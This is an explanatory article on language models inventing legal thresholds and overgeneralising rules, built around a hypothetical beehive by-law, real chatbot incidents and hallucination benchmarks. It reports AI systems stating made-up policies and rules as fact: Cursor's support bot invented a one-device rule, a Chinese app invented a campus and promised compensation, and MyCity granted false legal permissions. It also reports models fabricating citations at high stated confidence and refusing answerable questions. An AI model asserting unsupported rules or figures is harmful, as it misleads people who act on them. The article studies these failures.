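# Invented thresholds and overgeneralised rules in language model answers

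## What does it mean for a rule to have no textual basis?

People now ask large language models what the law requires, such as how far a shed must stand from a fence or how long a tenant has to answer a notice. The reply often contains an exact figure. Sometimes that figure appears in no law, regulation or policy, and sometimes it comes from a real rule that governs other people, another place or another year. The reply may still present the figure as binding and attach a section number. Such replies have already misled people who acted on them.

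Understanding what is wrong with a reply like that requires some background on how a model produces answers and what gives a number a basis in a legal text.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities. If it picked "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77. This repeats until the model generates a token that marks the end of the response. The model generates numbers in the same way. After the words "hives must stand at least", a numeral is likely to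 come next whether or not any by-law contains one.

The probabilities come from training. The model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and after a wrong guess the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers it computes with, to make the right token likelier. The parameters come to store facts as a by-product. *Parametric memory* is whatever a model can reproduce from its parameters alone, without being given a document. It has gaps, and it includes nothing from after the date of training. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of legal research tools, points out that a model answering from memory about an obscure court case may give a realistic-sounding but wrong year. A small town's by-law is presumably even more obscure.

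One remedy is to let the model look things up. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) introduced a method, now known as RAG, that joins parametric memory to a separate store of documents, which people can inspect and can replace when the world changes. In the basic version, which Jurafsky and Martin set out in three steps, a search component first picks the passages that look most relevant to the question. Software then pastes them into the prompt with an instruction such as "Based on these texts, answer this question". Finally, the model generates an answer, using the same token loop as before. Computer scientists compare this to an open-book exam, which is fair as long as one remembers that the student can also answer from memory. The model still uses its parametric memory, so a sentence in the answer may draw on either that or the passages.

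Many RAG systems also attach citations, typically a bracketed number or a link after each claim. The simplest way to get them is to ask for them in the prompt, but the model then generates the citation markers like any other text. Some systems link claims to specific passages. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes software that divides each document into sentences and replies that link claims to the exact location of the sentences meant to support them. It advises developers who extract values from a document to check that each value has a citation, because the interface does not guarantee one. Even when a link is correct, the reader still has to check whether the cited sentence supports the claim.

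### Thresholds, and what counts as a basis for one

A *threshold* is a number in a rule that decides how the rule applies, such as a distance, deadline, age, amount or concentration. It has a *textual basis* when a passage in the governing text states it, or when it follows from such a passage by a step that someone can show. For example, if a by-law requires hives to stand "at the distance given in Schedule 2", and Schedule 2 gives 3 metres, the 3-metre threshold has a textual basis even though the section itself contains no figure. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, call this second kind of basis inferential support and limit it to explicit legal inferences through definitions, cross-references or exceptions. A guess about what a court would probably accept does not count, even if it is sensible.

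An *invented threshold* is a specific number presented as a rule that has no textual basis. "The by-law requires 3 metres" is a claim about a text, which anyone can check, whereas "three metres would probably be fine" is an opinion. Invented thresholds are one kind of *hallucination*, which is output that is false or unsupported but presented as fact.

An *overgeneralised rule* is a real rule stated or applied too broadly. The reply may drop a condition or an exception. Ontario's Bees Act, for example, sets minimum distances between hives and property lines but, according to the Ontario Beekeepers' Association's *Beekeeping Considerations for Municipal Bylaw Development*, none where the neighbouring land is vacant or agricultural. A reply that omits the exception tells a farmer beside such land to obey a limit that does not apply. Or the reply may apply the rule to someone it does not cover.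 Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of the deadline for appealing a civil judgment in the US federal courts, which is ordinarily 30 days but 60 when a federal agency is a party. A reply that gives 30 days to someone who has just lost a case against the Department of Veterans Affairs applies the ordinary deadline to a case that has the longer one.

### A hypothetical by-law about beehives

Suppose section 4 of a town's by-law on keeping animals reads, in full, "Beehives must stand at a reasonable distance from any boundary." A resident asks a model how far from the fence a hive has to be. The model answers that section 4 requires 3 metres and gives owners 14 days to move a hive that is too close.

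Section 4 exists and it is about beehives, so the citation looks sound. It contains neither number. If the rest of the by-law contains neither, both are invented thresholds. The 14 days is arguably the stranger of the two, since the 3 metres at least puts a figure on something that section 4 regulates, while the section has nothing in it about moving hives. (Graders could score the answer in several ways, depending for instance on whether they think "reasonable" contradicts a fixed distance or merely leaves it open.)

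A good answer would be that the by-law sets no fixed distance and requires a reasonable one. That is a full answer, not *abstention*, which means saying that the answer is unknown or that the sources do not contain it. Abstention would suit a search that found no part of the by-law. The model could then tell the resident only that it had found no distance, not that the town sets none. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, treats it as a spectrum and counts as partial abstention a reply that declines to answer and then supposes an answer. A resident who reads "I can't confirm the distance, but I suppose it is 3 metres" will most likely still measure out 3 metres. Taranukhin and Shwartz would have the system give whatever part of the answer the law supports, ask for missing facts and refuse only the unsupported claim.

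A claim is *grounded* when the cited passage supports it, *misgrounded* when the citation is real but does not support it, and *ungrounded* when it has no citation. Magesh and colleagues, who use these terms, warn that lawyers and computer scientists mean different things by them. In computer science, an answer is usually grounded if it sticks to the documents supplied, even if they are the wrong ones. Suppose the search returns the next town's by-law and the model repeats it faithfully, with a citation. A computer scientist could call that answer grounded, but in the legal sense it is misgrounded, because the by-law does not govern the resident's fence. The legal sense matters to anyone who intends to act on the answer.

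The reply "section 4 requires 3 metres" can be wrong for different reasons. In the table, the wording stays the same and the facts behind it change.

| Error | Facts behind the answer | What the 3 metres really is |
|---|---|---|
| Number found nowhere | Section 4 requires a "reasonable distance"; no by-law, draft or guide gives 3 metres | Nobody's rule |
| Neighbouring town's number | The next town's by-law requires 3 metres | A rule in force elsewhere |
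| Number from a draft | The council considered 3 metres, then adopted "reasonable distance" | A proposal that never became law |
| Repealed number | Section 4 required 3 metres until the council amended it | A rule that has ended |
| Misread number | Section 4 requires a reasonable distance from a boundary and 3 metres from a footpath | The limit for footpaths |
| Wrong citation | Section 7 requires 3 metres from a boundary; section 4 deals with registering hives | The correct rule, in another section |

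The number found nowhere is the plainest invented threshold. The draft number is also an invented threshold, even though it appears in a real document, because a draft has no legal force. The neighbouring town's number and the repealed number also have no basis in this town's current law, but "overgeneralised rule" describes the fault more exactly, because the model has applied a real rule in the wrong town or after its repeal. The misread number has no basis as a boundary distance, although the search found the right passage. The threshold is correct only in the last case, where the citation is misgrounded. A resident who obeys that threshold will comply with the law, but Magesh and colleagues would still count the reply as a hallucination because it falsely asserts that a source supports the claim.

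Checking that section 4 exists catches none of the six. Reading the current section 4 and finding no figure there exposes most of them, but a reader who only glances at it may miss the misreading, because "3 metres" is on the page. In the case of the wrong citation, a reader who finds no distance in section 4 may conclude that the model made it up, when the figure is in section 7. Checking the cited passage can therefore show that a claim is misgrounded, but not that a threshold is invented. To show that, someone has to search the whole governing text and any schedule or other document it incorporates.

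Taranukhin and Shwartz combine these checks into a single relation, *legal warrant*, written W(c, a, k). Here c is a claim, a is the authority offered for it (or a recorded absence of authority), and k is the legal context, including the place and the date. The claim has warrant when the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current on that date and has the legal status that the answer gives it. The repealed number shows why the relation needs k. The sentence "section 4 requires 3 metres" became false when the council amended the section, even though the sentence itself had not changed.

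### Why "reasonable" and "prompt" attract numbers

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit is a rule, since a speedometer reading is enough to show whether a driver broke it. A duty to drive no faster than is reasonable is a standard, and somebody has to weigh the road, the weather and the traffic to decide whether a driver broke it. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by whether their content is set before or after people act, with rules set before and standards after.

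That timing is awkward for somebody who wants to put a hive down this afternoon. They need to know how far away to put it, and "a reasonable distance" doesn't give them a number. Other people therefore supply numbers, as they do for almost any open standard, and many of these numbers have no legal force, though some do.

Courts set some thresholds when they interpret a text. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975) that, after an arrest without a warrant, the Fourth Amendment requires a "prompt" decision by a judge on probable cause before any extended detention. The Court considered what "prompt" meant in *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991). According to TMCEC's *Cnty. of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (2023), a short summary of the case, a jurisdiction that combines this decision with other pretrial proceedings must hold it as soon as is reasonably feasible, and no later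 than 48 hours after arrest. Perkins and Jamieson (1995), in *Judicial Probable Cause Determinations After County of Riverside v. McLaughlin*, note that the 48 hours include weekends. The textual basis for this threshold is the 1991 decision, so an answer that cites the Fourth Amendment's own words for it is misgrounded. A decision within 48 hours can still come too late if the arrested person proves that the delay was unreasonable, so "the police have 48 hours" overgeneralises the rule.

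Some courts are not allowed to set a numerical threshold. *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014) describes several cases in which the Supreme Court told lower courts to apply its standard without adding subsidiary rules. A figure that appears often in legal writing may therefore have no legal authority.

Regulators add figures too. British workplace regulations require a "reasonable" indoor temperature. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, explains in *What the law says* that an official code of practice suggests the temperature should normally be at least 16°C, or 13°C where much of the work involves rigorous physical effort. The employer still has to decide what is reasonable in a given workplace, and *Workplace temperatures*, the government's public guidance, states that no law sets a minimum or a maximum. "The law requires 16°C" is therefore wrong, although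 it would be true and useful to say that the code suggests 16°C.

Figures like these are useful because they let people act without hiring a lawyer, and following them is often enough to comply with a vague duty. HSE's *Cold stress* explains that employers who follow a set of British Standards on working in the cold will probably comply with the law, but can show compliance by other means. An experienced beekeeper's habit of leaving three metres might deserve the same respect. But an answer is wrong to say "section 4 requires" three metres when the distance comes from habit rather than the text.

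In real beekeeping, distances for hives may come from law, recommendation or informal agreement. An article in the Whanganui Chronicle, a New Zealand newspaper, describes a local by-law that depends on whether hives cause a nuisance, and an old "gentleman's agreement" among beekeepers about the distance between hives, which was a moral obligation but never a legal one. Kapiti Coast District Council, also in New Zealand, requires hives in non-urban areas to be at least 10 metres from any public place unless it grants an exemption. In Australia, Queanbeyan-Palerang Regional Council's *Keeping Backyard Bees* (2019) recommends a distance of 10 metres from a neighbour's dwelling.

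## What happened when people relied on such rules?

Cursor's and Air Canada's chatbots misstated their companies' own policies, while hunters in Idaho and business owners in New York got wrong answers about public law. A company can choose to remedy the mistake by honouring the policy its chatbot made up, but a hunter who is told that duck season opens a day early is still bound by the legal date.

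### Cursor's one-device rule

Cursor is a programming assistant made by Anysphere. In April 2025, some customers found that switching computers logged them out. One asked customer support about it and got an email from "Sam". According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that the email called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy.

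Sam was an AI support bot, and the policy did not exist. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, wrote on Reddit that the bot's response was incorrect and that customers were free to use several machines. He later attributed the logouts to a security update. The company fixed the fault, refunded affected customers and began labelling AI-written support replies. By then the story had spread among programmers online, and Goldman mentions reports of cancelled subscriptions but does not say how many.

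The customer had a technical fault, but the answer blamed a rule and gave a number and a reason for it. This was hard to doubt because it explained the logouts. Anyone who had just been logged out seemed to have proof that the rule was in force, and security is an ordinary reason for a software company to restrict logins. The security explanation was also close to the truth, given what Truell said about the update.

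Cursor may have had a similar rule. According to one reply in the Cursor forum thread *Can a Cursor subscription be used on two devices simultaneously*, the system might treat simultaneous use as abuse and log out one of the devices, but using one computer at work and another at home is fine. If the bot was working from text like that, it overgeneralised the rule by dropping the condition about simultaneous use. However, the simpler explanation is that the bot invented the rule, because the press accounts do not trace its wording to any document and Truell's denial was flat.

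### Air Canada's 90 days

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes a screenshot of the reply, which invited customers who had already travelled to apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, where the airline ruled out requests made after travel was complete.

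Moffatt booked the flight, booked another one home a few days later and applied for the reduced rate on 17 November, well inside the 90 days. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had also linked to the correct page. Moffatt took the dispute to the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia.

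The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The duty followed from the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer. On the other points, Air Canada mainly argued that the correct rule was available elsewhere on the site. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said the airline had not explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

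Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares the tribunal calculated. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

Air Canada tried to rely on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but never submitted the relevant part as evidence. The decision therefore establishes that the chatbot's answer contradicted the bereavement page, but not where the 90 days came from.

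The decision also leaves open what kind of chatbot this was. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind it used, and Rivers describes it only as an automated system that responds to a user's prompts. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, a trade-press article from July 2026, goes further than the decision by presenting the case as one of an AI filling a gap in its knowledge. The exchange took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the decision does not rule out that an employee typed a mistaken rule into a script. The case is therefore useful on liability but is not evidence of how language models behave.

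### Hunting seasons from the wrong documents

In October 2025 Idaho Fish and Game warned hunters against getting season dates from AI or search engines. Its notice, *Don't trust AI for hunting and fishing regulations; go to the source*, reports that officers were meeting people in the field who had incorrect information, and that this had led to tickets.

The warning stems from an incident in the southeast of the state, where wardens caught a waterfowl hunter out a day early, according to *Ain't nothing like the real thing* (2025), a newspaper report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The hunter had got the opening date from an online search, and the wardens found that the AI answer had drawn on a failed proposal. In the agency's fuller account, reported by Heinz (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence Fools Hunters Into Shooting Ducks On The Wrong Day*, the dates had come up at commission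 meetings, but the published regulations contained different ones. Agency staff then looked for other mistakes and found that a search for the rules on one Idaho river returned those for a river with a similar name in Arkansas.

The Wyoming Game and Fish Department's *AI-generated information can be inaccurate* describes search answers that presented failed bills, still listed on the state legislature's website, as current law. Some answers stated the opposite of the actual rules. Outdoor Life's *‘AI Told Me Duck Season Was Open’* reports that the department learned of the problem from a member of the public, who had seen a printed AI overview of hunting regulations on a local bulletin board. The department's spokeswoman called the overview "completely inaccurate." People who read the printout presumably did not have the links to its sources.

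The known harm is small. Roger Phillips, the Idaho agency's spokesman, told Outdoor Life that others had been cited for similar reasons, but he did not call the problem widespread. He could not be certain that the duck hunter had made an honest mistake, since blaming AI is a convenient excuse. Wyoming knew of no citations. American Hunter's *Game Departments Warning Hunters About AI-Generated Misinformation* (2025) reports that the Idaho hunters received only warnings, but it also quotes the agency's notice, which is the better source and mentions citations.

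The Illinois Department of Natural Resources reviewed AI-generated answers to common hunting questions and found them frequently flawed, conflicting or incorrect (*IDNR reminds hunters to be mindful of technology use in the field*, 2025). The notice gives no figures, so the share of bad answers is unknown.

### New York City's advice to businesses

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners check city rules easily. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot's answers would have let employers take a cut of their workers' tips and let landlords turn away tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. Another answer allowed shops to refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. The chatbot also failed to answer correctly about the minimum wage.

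Most of these were permissions. An invented limit often only inconveniences the reader, as when a beekeeper moves a hive that could have stayed where it was, but a business that acts on an invented permission breaks the law. The Markup's evidence comes from tests, however, so it shows what would happen if a business followed the advice and doesn't document any business that did.

The city kept the chatbot running. Eric Adams, the mayor at the time, promised to fix the problems, and officials improved some of the answers. They also added a disclaimer telling users not to treat the responses as legal or professional advice, and appeared to narrow the range of questions it would answer. By January 2026, visitors had to accept the chatbot's limitations before they could use it, although the city had meant it to tell businesses what the rules were.

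That month the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, leaving a notice that the "beta test has ended". City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (July 2026) confirms that Mamdani got rid of it.

### Which kinds of error these were

Sorting these answers by the six kinds of error in the beehive example requires knowing where each answer came from, and only the wildlife agencies traced the source of theirs.

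| Answer | Kind of error | Grounds for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor: one device per subscription | Number found nowhere | A founder denied that any such policy existed |
| Air Canada: 90 days from ticket issue | Number found nowhere, provisionally | The bereavement page contradicts it, but the tribunal never saw the tariff |
| Idaho: opening day for ducks | Number from a draft | The agency traced the date to a proposal |
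| Idaho: rules for a river | A neighbour's rule, in this case Arkansas's | The agency found the similarly named river |
| Wyoming: failed bills | Rule from a draft | The agency found the bills on the legislature's website |
| MyCity: shops may refuse cash | Possibly a repealed rule | The answer may have been right before the 2020 law |
| MyCity: tips and vouchers | None of the six | The answers denied a prohibition and added no number |

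The duck-hunting date would pass a quick check, because a hunter who traced it to its source would find it in an official record. To spot the error, the hunter would also need to know that the commission had settled on a different date. Cursor's customers had no document to check, so only the company could tell them that the rule was false.

None of the answers is known to have been a misreading of the right passage or a correct rule with the wrong section number. Such errors may be more common than this suggests. These stories came out because a warden, a customer or a reporter noticed a conflict, and a correct rule with the wrong section number rarely causes one. No one in these stories relied on a fabricated case citation, which is an error better known from court filings.

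### Who answers for an invented policy

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. However, the case was small, and the employee who represented the airline did not submit its contract terms as evidence. A company that submitted terms excluding late claims would at least have an argument that Rivers did not have to rule on.

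A German court has since reached a similar result. A cosmetic surgery clinic's website chatbot described the two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither doctor held. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop, according to Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), which notes that the judgment was not yet final in early June. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reads the two cases as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's site. The Hamm case concerned credentials and led to an order to stop making the claim, so it does not settle what a customer could recover after relying on an invented refund rule.

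A Chinese case had the opposite outcome. In June 2025 a user with the surname Liang asked an AI application about a university, and it made up a campus. When Liang objected, the application promised compensation if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* gives the promised sum as 100,000 yuan and Liang's claim as 9,999 yuan. The promise was itself an invented policy with an exact figure. The court rejected the claim. According to Sixth Tone, it held that an AI has no civil status and cannot make a legally binding declaration, and that the developer had not authorised it to make one for the company. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* adds that the court ruled in January 2026, that neither side appealed, and that Chinese courts now ask whether the provider was at fault.

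Both the Canadian tribunal and the Chinese court refused to treat the software as a legal person. In the Hangzhou case, this meant that nobody was bound by the software's promise. In British Columbia, the airline was responsible for a careless statement about its own fares to its own customer, Moffatt. He won on negligence, so the tribunal did not have to find that the chatbot had made a binding promise. A customer misled by a company's support bot is in a much better position than someone who asks a general-purpose application about a third party.

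PYMNTS goes too far in concluding that courts, regulators and insurers now agree that a company is responsible for what its model says. The regulator it mentions is FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States. According to PYMNTS, FINRA treats hallucinations as a compliance concern in its 2026 oversight report and tells firms to develop procedures for AI agents that may exceed the user's intended scope. A duty to manage these risks doesn't determine who compensates a misled client.

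Where the rule is public law, wildlife agencies hold the person who followed the wrong answer responsible. Idaho's notice states that bad information from the internet is "no excuse". Wyoming expects people to check AI answers against official sources, and warns that violations can bring fines, jail time or the loss of hunting privileges. Neither notice addresses whether the search company owes the hunter anything.

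MyCity raises a harder problem because the government itself supplied the wrong answer. Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, brought up the Air Canada case during a panel discussion about the chatbot. "That can't happen to government," Kim said, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024), and he then talked about losing the public's trust. He was probably talking about what the city could risk rather than its legal position. The Canadian, German and Chinese rulings all concerned private companies, and they leave open whether a restaurant that took its waiters' tips on MyCity's advice and was fined for it could have recovered the fine from the city.

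## How often do models state rules that the sources do not contain?

To estimate how common such mistakes are, researchers put hundreds or thousands of questions to several models and check the answers. Reported error rates range from less than 0.1% to more than 70%. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted and what they gave the models to read.

Few studies count invented thresholds separately. Most count every false or unsupported statement about the law, so a made-up 14-day deadline and a wrong subsection number may be counted together. According to *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), a paper on tax questions, earlier research on abstention has not focused on legal reasoning with missing information. The rates below are therefore only indirect evidence of how often models invent thresholds.

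### Answers from memory

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues published the first systematic figures on legal hallucination in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024). They asked models about randomly chosen US federal court cases, for example who wrote the majority opinion or whether the court affirmed the decision below. In the first version of the paper, hallucination rates ranged from 69% for ChatGPT 3.5 to 88% for Llama 2. Later papers usually quote 58% to 88%, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) attributes the 58% to GPT-4. All of these models are long out of date, and errors about details such as a judge's name don't show how often models invent rules.

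Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, used questions closer to those a tenant or an employee would ask. They took 100 problems from a legal advice forum on Reddit, covering housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. They removed details that identified a place, then asked about each problem as if it had arisen in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were asked to answer the question, cite the exact section of a law, and summarise that section. Two lawyers then looked up the provisions cited in all 900 answers and compared them with the summaries.

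A summary that was right in most essential respects, but not all, counted as a minor hallucination. Anything worse was a major one.

| City | Any hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |
| All three | 54% | 36% |

The errors in the two columns affect users quite differently. When asked how long a landlord in Los Angeles can hold on to a tenant's deposit, the model correctly answered 21 days but cited subsection (g)(1) of the California statute instead of (h)(1). The lawyers marked this as a minor hallucination, but a tenant who relied on the 21 days would still have been right. In a major hallucination, an answer about a defendant in Sydney who flees before trial cited a section on how offenders can challenge the loss of their parole.

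Models named a law that does not exist in only 0.5% of the answers. The other hallucinations had a non-existent section number or a wrong summary, so checking that the law exists would have caught hardly any of the hallucinations.

The results for Sydney also varied with the kind of law. Answers that cited Australia's national employment statute had a hallucination rate of 39%, while all 32 answers that cited the state's tenancy statute contained a hallucination. Curran and colleagues suspect that training data contains less text about the laws of smaller places, but they had no access to that data. If they are right, answers about town by-laws should be even less reliable.

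Models could also answer that no written law applied. They did so 86 times, and 75 of those answers came from Gemini. The published hallucination rates include these answers in the total but never count them as hallucinations. Excluding them raises Gemini's overall rate from 53% to 71%, moving it from second-highest to highest of the three models. A model's rate can therefore look better because it gives this answer more often, whether or not the answer is correct.

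Curran and colleagues asked each model every question ten times and graded the answer it repeated word for word most often. Hallucinations were less common in answers that were repeated more often. The rank correlation was −0.891 for all hallucinations and −0.939 for major ones, where −1 would mean that the hallucination rate fell with every extra repetition. These figures compare groups of answers, so a frequently repeated answer can still be wrong.

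A model's stated confidence seems to be a much poorer guide. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested three models on data protection law. The models answered questions about the European Union's GDPR almost perfectly, but fabricated most of their citations to the Saudi equivalent. In 91% of the fabrications, the model rated its confidence at 0.8 or higher out of 1. Some answers attributed deadlines from the Saudi implementing regulations to the statute, so the number was real but the citation was wrong.

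### Answers with the text supplied

Giving models the law in the prompt reduces how often they cite false laws and precedents, but the size of the reduction varies widely by model. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the laws and precedents that models mentioned in their exam essays. Adding the law cut the share that were false from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus, but only from 30.8% to 22.8% for OpenAI's o3.

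In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) tested four models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) on 510 entire commercial contracts in which experts had already marked 41 types of clause. For each type, the model had to extract the clause or report that the contract had none. Each model went through the contracts three times, which produced 249,252 results in total.

Models stated terms that the contract did not contain in two ways. They reported between 7.7% and 19.1% of absent clauses as present, depending on the model. They also got the content wrong in 51% to 57% of the clauses they correctly detected, with large differences between clause types.

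| Type of clause | Examples | Wrong content, range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Liability caps, minimum orders | 66.8–74.3% |
| Obligation | Non-compete terms, audit rights | 64.8–73.6% |
| Factual | Parties, governing law | 36.0–46.9% |
| Temporal | Expiry dates, notice periods | 29.0–35.1% |

The numeric error rate of about seven in ten counts any mismatch in a numeric clause, even when the number itself is right. Across all types, 62% to 71% of the content errors concerned the scope of a clause. A single model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did all the grading, and no experts checked its verdicts. It had to fail any answer that left out an exception or included one missing from the experts' version, so a model could fail for copying too much of a clause even with every figure correct. Deadlines and notice periods are also thresholds, but they fall in the temporal group,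 where models did best.

Two models with the same overall rate can also make opposite mistakes. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 32B both got about 52% of clauses wrong. To separate them, Yadav and Gurugubelli calculate a Risk Direction Index:

RDI = (p_extra − p_missing) / 100

Here p_extra is the percentage of content errors that add a condition the contract lacks, and p_missing is the percentage that drop a condition it has. GPT-5.2 scored +0.161 and Qwen3 −0.202, so GPT-5.2 tended more to invent terms, while Qwen3 tended more to overgeneralise real ones by dropping their conditions.

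Yadav and Gurugubelli then tried to reduce the errors with a staged debate, in which one model (Gemma 4 26B) plays several roles. A "Skeptic" challenges each extracted clause, a "Supporter" defends it with exact quotations, and other roles search the contract again and make the final decision. For a numeric clause, the Skeptic checks whether the contract states the exact value or whether the value is a plausible assumption about what such clauses usually contain. For a date or notice period, it checks whether the value might be common boilerplate. Anyone who reads that a by-law requires 3 metres could make the same checks.

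On 120 contracts, the debate cut the number of fabricated clauses from 524 to 287, but the number of real clauses with the wrong content fell only from 642 to 641. Yadav and Gurugubelli argue that the Skeptic can detect that a clause is missing, but shares the first answer's assumptions about what such a clause normally contains, because both come from the same model. The result comes from one run with one model.

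### Questions with no answer in the documents

An *absence test* asks for something that the documents do not contain. For example, a tester could give a model the beehive by-law, which sets no deadline for moving a hive, and ask how many days the owner has. The correct answer is that the by-law sets no deadline, and any number is an invented threshold.

Asking for a fact that the source does not contain gives the cleanest count because the tester knows beforehand that every specific answer is wrong. Nobody has to judge whether a summary is right in "most" essential respects, which two lawyers can disagree about. However, the tester has to be certain that the fact is absent. The test also needs questions that do have answers, since a model that always declined would otherwise get a perfect score. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test on Arctic science, asks each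 question twice, once with the correct option and once without it. This distinguishes models that abstain even when the correct option is present from those that choose an answer when it is missing.

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) describes RIKER, a method that makes sure some answers are absent from the documents by creating the facts first and the documents afterwards. A program fills a database with fictional people, properties and amounts, then uses templates to generate leases, sales reports and staff evaluations from it. Some questions are about people or companies that appear in none of the documents. Others are about a detail that one document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The scoring program compares replies with the database, so the method needs no model judge. Because everything in the documents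 is fictional, a model cannot get the answer right from memory.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, applied the method to 35 open-weight models, processing 172 billion tokens. With about 32,000 tokens of documents in the prompt, the best model, GLM 4.5, fabricated answers to 1.19% of the questions about absent facts. Most of the other leading models fabricated 5% to 7%, and the median model about 25%. These are best-case rates, since Roig reports each model at the randomness setting that gave the fewest fabrications. Fabrication rates generally rose with longer documents. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested fabricated at least 10% of answers, and GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% to 70%.

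A model that is good at finding facts may still fabricate an answer when a fact is missing. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both answered about 90% of the questions whose answers were in a single document, so they would have scored about the same on a test with only answerable questions. On the questions about absent facts, Llama fabricated answers 49.5% of the time and GLM 3.4%.

The number of questions also affects the measured fabrication rate. In the 2025 study, Qwen3 Next 80B fabricated 40.9% of the time at 32,000 tokens, but its lowest rate in the larger study was 7%. The earlier test had only about a dozen questions about absent facts, repeated eight times, and Roig had already suspected that the high figure came from having too few questions.

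*FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 700 prescription drug labels, the legally authoritative documents on those drugs in the United States. It includes 3,935 questions that the labels do not answer. One question template asks for the "threshold value" of a biomarker (a measurable sign such as a blood-test result) at which treatment with the drug should begin. A program fills in a medical term that appears nowhere in the label, so a model that replies with a number has invented a threshold. The published rate combines this template with all the others, so it does not show how often models invent thresholds in particular.

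The ten models gave unsupported answers to 3.4% of these questions on average. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 22.6%, and the other nine for between 0.3% and 3.9%. The models also refused many questions that the labels do answer, on average 17% of those that needed one section of the label and 28% of those that needed two. Claude Opus 4.6 refused the fewest of both kinds. Qwen3 14B and GPT-4o-mini, which gave the fewest unsupported answers, refused about a third of the two-section questions, so they avoided inventing answers partly by answering less often.

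Four models took both Roig's test and this one.

| Model | Unsupported answers, drug labels | Fabricated answers, RIKER at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.3% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.9% | 21.0% |

Both tests supply the documents and ask about something they don't contain, yet the same model does at least five times worse on one than on the other. Neither study tested why, but there are several possible reasons. The drug labels are short, averaging about 7,700 tokens. RIKER's collections contain many similar documents, so there may be another lease nearby with a pet deposit to copy, and some of its questions require a reply with only a number. It may also be easier to notice that a medical term has nothing to do with a drug than that a lease has no pet clause. A question about the distance between a hive and a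 fence is more like the lease question, because the by-law is where one would expect to find the answer.

The abstention rate in an absence test depends on what counts as abstaining. *DeclineCraft* (2026) scored the same replies under two rules. Models without retrieval abstained on 17.1% of the unanswerable questions when only outright abstentions counted, and on 49.5% when rejecting the question's premise also counted. The choice matters for legal questions because the stricter rule would give no credit to an answer such as "the by-law sets no fixed distance", which rejects a premise.

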